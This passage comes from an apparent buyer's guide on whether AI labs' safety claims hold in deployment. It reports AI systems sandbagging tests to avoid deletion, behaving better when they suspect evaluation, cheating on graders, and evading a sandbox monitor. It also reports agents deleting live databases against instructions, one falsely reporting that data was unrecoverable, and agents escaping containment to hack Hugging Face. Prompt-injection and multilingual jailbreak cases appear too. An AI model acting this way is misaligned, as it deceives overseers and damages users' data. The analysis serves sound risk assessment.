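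The researchers used a language model to search the agents' transcripts for an explanation. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete software on real data, to discover that it would miss patients and, when they did, to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents' software had a 24-point advantage, which fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. This supports the idea that responsibility became diffuse in teams, although a statistical adjustment can't prove the cause. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

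More discussion and review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for meeting the specification and able to change anyone's code. Together, these changes raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone.

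An insurer can apply this by asking the integrator which agent checks the final decision and whether that agent can stop a payment. The insurer shouldn't expect the same gains, because the experiment forced a choice between safety and cost and included only Claude models. An agent with authority over all the others would also need broader access, so an attack on it could do more damage.

### Agents that serve different people

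A different problem appears when each person has their own agent. After a storm, for example, 16 adjusters' assistants might all try to book the same few building surveyors. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such conflicts in 77 scenarios with five models. It compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each agent served one person.

In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12%, compared with 32% for a single Sonnet 5 agent. Larger teams often did less. For example, as Sonnet 5 teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

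A second setting, a fully booked clinic, is closer to an insurer's work. Agents had to find timely appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. When each patient's facts arrived in one call, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 92.8% of the time and the single agent 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's fell only to 92.6%. Claims files also grow over weeks of emails and calls, so an integrator that tests its agents only on complete files could miss this kind of failure.

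Which remedy worked depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions about when to book and how to use information from other callers raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In a third setting, personal assistants arranging group orders and bookings often completed them before reading messages from the other agents. Letting only a lead agent complete the order barely helped, but software that made the agent read its messages first fixed 73.1% of Opus 5 runs that had previously failed.

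Of those failed cases, 45.5% succeeded when rerun unchanged. One successful run after an integrator attempts a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

The comparison also favours the single agent, because it received everyone's requests directly while the team's agents had to pass information to each other. The insurer could gain this advantage by combining all the adjusters' assistants into one, but that agent would need access to every adjuster's files. The insurer usually can't include customers' agents, because those belong to someone else.

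### What carries over for each type of claim

After fine-tuning, a claim that a model *cannot* do something was safer to carry over than a claim that it *does not*. Adding tools or other agents weakens that distinction, because they can supply an ability the model lacks on its own. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws much more often than single agents did.

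| Type of claim | After the integrator adds a scaffold | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Carries over only if the lab tested with tools at least as powerful; otherwise treat a "cannot" claim as unproven | Weak, because the main comparisons above measured other things |
| Refusal of harmful requests | May hold for an assistant that passes on the whole question and only answers; measure again for an agent that acts | Moderate, with large differences between models |
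| Resistance to prompt injection | Carries over only to a similar setting with the same safeguards and a similar number of attempts | Strong that rates vary, but weak for any particular product |
| The model's own conduct | Measure again, especially for teams and agents with real permissions | Moderate for teams, but mostly from Claude models |
| Reliability | Measure again in the finished product, with information arriving as it will in use | Moderate, with results that differ by task |
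| Safeguards and company process | The lab's internal procedures carry over; protections in its app may be missing from the API | Strong for Anthropic's app; confirm each protection with the integrator |

### What labs could publish

Labs could make their results carry over better by describing the test configuration as precisely as they describe the model. For each test, a card could list the system prompt, tools and safeguards, and give results for the API with and without the lab's recommended protections. Injection results would be much easier to use if the lab reported the number of scenarios and the share that failed after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A lab that sells models for teams of agents could also publish safety results for such teams. The card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on multi-agent work, but in the chapter on capabilities.

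The most useful addition would be the test software and a sample of the cases. An integrator could run the cases on the bare model to check that it gets roughly the lab's result, then run them through its own product. The difference would show how much the scaffold changed the result.

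## Which claims survive new settings and new model versions

A system card no longer describes what an insurer's customer is dealing with if the insurer uses the model in ways the lab never tested, or if the lab replaces the model while the insurer's product keeps the same name. The first can happen even when the insurer leaves the model unchanged. For example, a claimant might write in Tamil, send forty messages over two weeks, or have just lost a parent.

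### Other languages, longer conversations and vulnerable people

Refusals used to depend heavily on language. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into Zulu with an ordinary translation service, and GPT-4 helped with 53% of them, compared with less than 1% in English. Labs have since trained their models in more languages. But in 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that the strength of their safeguards still varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of automated graders varied too, so an insurer that tests its assistant in Tamil needs someone who reads Tamil to check the grades.

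The length of a conversation may matter more than its language. *JMedEthicBench*, the Japanese medical test mentioned earlier, tested 27 models in conversations designed to weaken their refusals. The median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 as the conversations went on. Commercial models held up well, while specialised medical models were weaker in both Japanese and English, so language was probably not the main cause of their weakness.

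Long conversations also make ordinary work less reliable. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average with the pieces, mainly because the models became less consistent. They often guessed early and then stuck with the guess. The insurer should therefore test its assistant on insurance claims whose details arrive over several messages.

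OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages. The same year, Moore and colleagues found that several models, including newer and larger ones, sometimes encouraged delusional thinking when responding to people with symptoms of mental illness. These findings also matter to an insurer, because some of its customers write soon after a death or a serious accident. Its tests should include such messages both at the start of a conversation and late in a long one.

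Most of these results come from models that labs have since replaced. The results can help the insurer decide which conditions to test, but they don't show what failure rate to expect.

### Why a good average can hide bad cases

Even a current model with an excellent average score can fail repeatedly on particular cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model had to answer every variant correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average.

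If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass about 61% of families (0.97^16). The best models did better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

An insurer can catch some of the assistant's inconsistent errors by running an insurance claim through it twice and sending the claim to staff if the answers differ, but this won't catch errors the assistant makes every time. Adding a second model may not help, because models often fail on the same question. In one family of four question variants, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, although they made few mistakes on the other three.

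The average also puts only a loose limit on a small group's failure rate. If an assistant fails on a share *f* of all claims, and a group makes a share *g* of them, the group's failure rate could be as high as *f*/*g*. In the earlier example, where 2% of customers write in Tamil, an overall failure rate of 1% could mean that the assistant gets half of the Tamil claims wrong.

The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of question families that used text alone and 64% to 89% of those with images. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers. A good result on typed insurance claims is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle scanned forms and photographs of dented cars. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. An assistant could make a similar mistake with a policy that has one unusual clause.

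Results also depend on how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Labs let customers choose this setting, and many choose it based on cost. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families at a very high setting but 74.3% at a low one. An integrator that lowers the setting to save money may lose much of the consistency that the buyer paid for.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the 85.8% does not estimate how well models do on everyday work. The insurer can still use the method by taking 100 real claims, writing three harmless variations of each by changing the names, the order of the facts and the layout, and running every version four times. This would reveal errors that a single run of the 100 claims would miss.

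### Tests that a model recognises

A test is an unusual setting, and models increasingly recognise when they are in one. In 96% of runs in one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

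A model that considers whether it is being tested may still decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's measure is closer to what a buyer needs. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the measure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.

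How much this weakens a claim about conduct depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real work. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the lab will measure a misconduct rate of about 1.2%. If it suspects one in only 20% of customers' runs, their rate will be 4.2%. But if it suspects one in 96% of customers' runs too, their rate will also be about 1.2%, and the lab's result will be accurate. The 96% figure covers only test runs, so it can't establish which case is closer to the truth.

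A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence to the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

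peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one task. It still shows how a buyer could misread an improvement between versions. On a wider set of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a real flaw in its scoring, and peralice suspects that it lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from better recognition of traps. Anthropic and AISI disagree about a similar question, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when the two organisations investigated its attack on a real developer, and it is unclear whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

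Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness limits its conclusions. Its August 2026 risk report lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes, and the company has said that Mythos 5.2's suspicion of tests makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and the company doesn't try to stop it from noticing tests. Consistency is a sensible aim because a capable model will probably notice many tests anyway, but a buyer can't yet check how far Anthropic has achieved it.

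Bad test results remain informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 had attacked people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. A buyer should therefore give a lab's report of misconduct nearly full weight and be more cautious about a clean result.

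A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort other claims too. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed. A low score is therefore evidence that a model cannot do something only if the model tried. Recognition can also make scores too high, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted the answers.

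### Whether a buyer's own tests suffer less

An insurer that tests an assistant on last year's emails has an advantage over the lab because the emails are real. Running the assistant on today's claims, alongside the insurer's normal process, is better still because the inputs are the same as in ordinary use and give little sign of a test.

The advantage is smaller for rare and malicious cases, which the insurer has to invent. A fraudulent email from "Test Customer 3", or a payment system that returns the same reply to every request, could show the agent that it is being tested. OpenAI has found that realistic data and tool responses make tests harder to spot, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The insurer can edit genuine emails instead of writing new ones, and connect the agent to a full copy of its payment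 software.

The insurer can also check how convincing its invented claims are. In earlier work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. The insurer could mix 50 invented claims with 50 genuine ones and ask the model to sort them. If it sorts 90 correctly, the invented claims are too obvious and need rewriting. A score near 50 would be reassuring, though it wouldn't prove that the model detected none of the invented claims.

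A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a test, as Mythos 5 did. A genuine insurance claim with an implausible story, or a staff instruction containing the word "test", might lead an agent to act as if the consequences weren't real. Limits on payments and data access protect the insurer whether the agent treats a task as real or as a test.

### How a model changes under the same name

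A lab usually lets customers choose between a pinned version and an alias. A pinned version is a specific release, often with a date in its name, and the customer's software keeps using it until the lab retires it. An alias, such as a name ending in "latest", sends requests to whichever release the lab currently prefers. If an integrator uses an alias, the insurer's model can change overnight even though the integrator hasn't changed its own code.

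Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but the lab can still change the filters that run before and after the model, and faults in the lab's computer systems can degrade the answers. In August and September 2025, three such faults made some of Claude's answers worse without any new release. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

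Pinned versions also expire. Eddy (2026) explains in *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* that vendors typically first run the old and new models side by side while they move users across. The vendor can then reuse the old model's hardware. Because computing power is expensive, labs have a strong reason to retire old models, but every retirement forces the customer to repeat its tests. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions in the summer of 2026, but before they could evaluate it, Google had deprecated it and was redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

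A lab can also withdraw a model without the usual notice. Anthropic has had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). An insurer that depends on one model for its claims should approve a second one in advance.

Gartner calls the gap between how an AI behaved in a company's tests and how it behaves in use "behavioural drift". Capellari and Zimmerhansl (2026) warn in *AI Model Updates Are Now a Board Level Revenue Risk* that this gap is often invisible until it disrupts an important decision. The insurer can make it more visible by running the same 200 saved claims through the model every night. If ordinary variation changes about two recommendations a night, an update that changed another 5% would raise the number to about 12, and staff would notice the next morning.

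### Whether newer versions are safer

Newer models are usually better on average, but not on every measure. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person could ignore the marks, but they could break an integrator's software. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions, so the same update made claims about safety look better and claims about coding look worse.

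Recent models show the same pattern. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models describes their safety results as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. Fable 5.1's filters also changed to let customers at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities. A software company would probably welcome this change, but its approval file for Fable 5 would no longer describe what its staff could do with the new version.

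In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 clearly improved on Fable 5.1, passing 73.7% of question families compared with 49.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat the older GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting, 92.4% to 83.4%, but at the low setting it passed only 74.3%, compared with 80.9% for the older model. The gap at the low setting is small enough to be chance, but a company that uses that setting has no good reason to assume the upgrade will help.

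New model versions can also weaken a control the buyer has already tested. AISI told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. An insurer that uses software to monitor its agent should retest that software with each new model.

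Outside testing doesn't always continue from one version to the next. According to Jones (2026), the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it, which had not happened with earlier models. Even when the same tester evaluates a later version, the results may not be comparable. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 difficult software tasks in June. For Mythos 5.2, it relied mainly on one model-training task and on information from Anthropic.

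### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest documented case of a harmful update involved a model whose name didn't change. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI later said it had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them. Together, the changes probably weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

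The update passed OpenAI's usual checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company decided to go ahead. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

GPT-4o's system card dated from August 2024, so a company that relied on it in April 2025 had a description of a model that OpenAI had since updated several times. Pinning a dated version through the API would have avoided the new sycophantic behaviour, but a company whose staff used ChatGPT could not do this. A nightly test of insurance claims decisions might also have missed the behaviour, unless some of the saved cases involved a customer who was angry, or who was wrong and wanted agreement.

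### Which changes should reopen a decision

A company should base how much approval work it does for a new model version on what changed, because labs release versions so often that it would be working almost constantly if it repeated the full approval for each one. A company that has pinned an older version can skip some releases, but it will then miss improvements such as those in Fable 5.2.

| Change | Reasonable response |
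|---|---|
| The lab changes its filters | Rerun the harmful requests and the harmless ones that sound alarming |
| The lab releases a new version, or the integrator changes the reasoning setting | Rerun all saved cases, test the monitor again, and run the old and new configurations side by side before switching |
| The assistant will serve a new language or customer group, or read a new type of document | Test a fresh sample from that group, because the old approval doesn't cover it |
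| The lab or an outside tester reports new misconduct in the version already in use | Check whether the approval relied on the claim now in doubt, and tighten limits in the meantime |
| The lab announces a retirement date | Count back from that date to leave time for testing, repairs and a decision |

The fourth row matters because a claim can weaken even if the model stays the same. When Anthropic released the 5.1 models, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, which involved models that customers were already using.

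The insurer should ask the integrator to use a pinned version and to forward the lab's notices the day they arrive, because the notice period in the lab's standard terms can be short.

### The six types of claim

The evidence is strongest for reliability, where researchers have compared many current models directly. It is weaker for refusals, because most studies of how language and long conversations affect them used older models. It is weakest for conduct, because nobody outside the labs can easily compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in deployment.

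| Type of claim | Same model in a new setting | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Mostly carries over, if the lab has good evidence that the model tried its best in the tests | Does not carry over, since newer models can usually do more |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Measure again in each language and late in long conversations | Measure again, since results can move either way |
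| Resistance to prompt injection | Carries over only to similar material; test other languages and images separately | Measure again, even if the lab reports an improvement |
| The model's own conduct | Treat reported misconduct as likely to carry over, and clean results as weak evidence | Measure again, since a better score may reflect better recognition of tests |
| Reliability | The average does not carry over to a particular group or type of document | Often improves overall, but can worsen for some cases or settings |
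| Safeguards and company process | Filters carry over if they work in the new language; company procedures carry over unchanged | Can change with or without a new version, so check the lab's notices and test the filters regularly |

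## What deployment failures show about the claims behind them

Companies seldom publish their reasons for approving an AI product. Those reasons mostly come out after the product fails, when a tribunal, regulator, security researcher or unhappy customer puts the details on record. The six cases below are documented well enough to examine what the supplier claimed or warned, what the deployer assumed, and whether documents, tests or limits would have prevented the failure.

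| Case | What the deployer used | Known cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Software that summarises hospital patients' records | No fine and no reported injury | A false claim, according to the state of Texas |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | An office assistant that reads emails and files | No known theft of data | A true claim used outside its conditions |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | GPT-4o, for a government report | Part of a fee of about A$440,000 | A warning that nobody acted on |
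| PocketOS, 2026 | A programming agent | A live database and its backups | A warning that nobody acted on |
| Air Canada, 2022 | A chatbot on its website | About C$812 | A failure that no supplier's document covered |
| Replit, 2025 | An agent that builds software | A live database, later recovered | A failure that no supplier's document covered |

### An error rate that hospitals could have checked

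Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the model made up. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the software their patients' data. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law, settled without a fine and agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises.

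To confirm a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Refuting the claim could take far fewer. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of containing at least one severe error. At the advertised rate, the chance would be only 3%. A hospital that found even one severe error in 3,000 summaries would have good reason to doubt the advertised rate.

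The hospitals could have learned something more easily by asking Pieces what it counted as severe and how many summaries it had checked. If Pieces had checked 10,000, the advertised rate would have been no more than a guess, even if it found no errors in them. This is the only one of the six cases where a careful reading of the supplier's own claim might have been enough.

### A true promise about permissions

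Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Microsoft tells customers that Copilot shows each user only what that user already has permission to see. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw that the security firm Aim Security had found and named EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions that made Copilot send out company data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

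The promise about permissions was true and would have stayed true during an attack, because Copilot would have been using the employee's own permissions. But it didn't cover outsiders who could influence Copilot through an email, so a company couldn't rely on it to keep them away from its files.

Relying on the supplier still worked fairly well here. Microsoft could fix the product for every customer at once, and few customers could have found the flaw themselves. The researchers had to get past Microsoft's existing filters against hidden instructions, so a buyer who tried a few simple attacks would probably have seen them fail. Limits on Copilot's access would have helped in the months before the fix, since a company that kept it away from salary files and merger plans would have had less sensitive data exposed.

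### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI and Microsoft warn customers that language models can invent facts. Deloitte Australia used OpenAI's GPT-4o, through Microsoft's cloud, while preparing a review of Australia's system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The employment department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used the model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. It did not say publicly whether the model had caused the errors, though such errors are typical of language models.

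The sources would have needed checking even with a better model. The original report listed about 140 of them, and if a model invents only one source in 200, a list that long has an even chance of containing at least one fake. At ten minutes per source and $60 an hour, checking the whole list would have taken about 23 hours and cost $1,400. The department could not set conditions on AI use it didn't know about, but it did get some of its money back, as people who rely on contracts would hope.

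A more specific warning preceded the data loss at the startup PocketOS in April 2026. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes how a programming agent on a routine task found a key to the company's cloud service, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. The agent was Cursor, another company's product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, an error that could lead a buyer to look for the wrong company's documents.

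Anthropic had reported in its system card for Opus 4.6, published that February, that the model sometimes found and used credentials without permission. PocketOS's setup depended on the agent not using a stray key. Its engineers may never have seen the warning, since Cursor's customers have no obvious reason to read Anthropic's system card. If they had read it, they could have searched the code for keys before giving the agent access.

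Testing would have caught the problem only if the test environment also contained a stray key. Human supervision would not have helped, because the deletion took nine seconds. Backups that the agent could not delete would have been the most dependable protection, because they would have worked even if nobody had read or tested anything.

Other companies have since had similar losses. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October an agent deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show. The agent had access to the production server, and the season was weeks from release,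 according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

### Failures that no supplier's document covered

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

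The tribunal's decision does not mention any claims by the chatbot's supplier. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so the chatbot probably did not run on a frontier model. But a chatbot on a current model could make the same mistake, and no lab could rule it out in a system card, because labs don't know an airline's refund rules.

Air Canada seems to have assumed that a correct page elsewhere on its website was enough. Asking the chatbot 50 questions about fares and comparing its answers with the policy would have challenged that assumption. The airline could also have made the chatbot quote the policy page instead of paraphrasing it. A full test of 300 cases at $10 each would have cost about as much as five such awards, so it would have been worthwhile only if the chatbot was misinforming other customers too. That seems likely, because the question is a common one.

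Replit, which sells an agent that builds software from a user's descriptions, advertised itself as the safest place for this kind of programming. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying the agent and had told it to make no more changes. It still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that he could not restore it. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

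The table puts Replit alongside Air Canada because "safest" is too vague to prove false. One could fairly argue that a company shouldn't make that claim for a product that lacks a separation as basic as the one between development and production databases, and count the claim as false instead. Lemkin's instruction to stop worked only if the model obeyed it, whereas the separation Replit added works even if the model disobeys. Lemkin's trial revealed the fault, as a test should, but it ran on data he wanted to keep.

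### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to stay isolated during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This was the best-known AI failure of the year, and it did not involve a deployer. It casts doubt on claims about how well a lab contains and monitors its own models, rather than claims about how a product behaves for customers.

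Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

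METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they call these agents "often-unreliable". They did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, so a buyer can use the report to understand what happened but not to judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

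OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its staff missed early signs. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff dealt with a related outage without realising what the agents were doing. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. That monitoring would probably have caught them earlier. OpenAI estimates that the version in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also ran these tests without safeguards that its customers get. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce the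 models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The hundredfold fall is a good reason not to use the break-in to predict how ChatGPT will behave at work, but a company that builds its own agent through the API can't assume the same reduction. OpenAI also ran the comparison itself, using the kind of cybersecurity task that had already gone wrong, which is very different from paying insurance claims.

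OpenAI also found that, before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that cannot finish its job may look for increasingly risky ways to do so. An insurer should therefore give its claims agent an acceptable way to stop. For example, if a customer has lost a receipt and can't replace it, the agent should be able to pass the claim to staff without the insurer counting this as a failure.

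OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its own customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true, but someone who read only OpenAI's could easily conclude that no company's customers were affected.

None of the three approaches to buying AI would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face was a bystander harmed by it, and a customer can't test a lab's research systems or limit what the lab's experimental agents do. Independent audits of the labs are better suited to this risk.

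### What California alleges and what advisers recommend

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

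OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

No court has yet ruled whether OpenAI's assurances were false. OpenAI could argue that the assurances were true of the systems they described and that the July tests were an exception. A customer faced much the same risk either way. Anyone who read that OpenAI monitored its agents needed to ask which ones it did not monitor.

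The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. But the court could count violations differently, and its orders could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

Lawyers and consultants quickly issued advice to buyers based on the incident. Kohel, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, recommends that companies ask how a supplier isolates its test environments, restricts network access and monitors its agents' tools, and that they update their contracts. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* focuses on the deployer's own agents. The law firm expects regulators, insurers and courts to ask who authorised an agent's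 action, what permissions the agent had, and whether the company can reconstruct events from its logs.

Most deployers will get more from Lowenstein Sandler's questions, because they can check the answers themselves. A bank that asks a lab about its test environments may receive a reassuring answer it cannot verify. It could still usefully ask whether the lab keeps customers' data separate from its research systems, since the agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

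In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick advises companies to add their own controls while regulators catch up, and to consider whether they need a frontier model for every task. Security specialists in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) object that OpenAI's report does not settle which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

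All of this advice comes from people who sell it, so it is poor evidence of how many customers changed contracts or suppliers. OpenAI's response affected buyers more directly. In August it slowed model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company that had planned around the next release might have had to wait.

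### What incident databases can add

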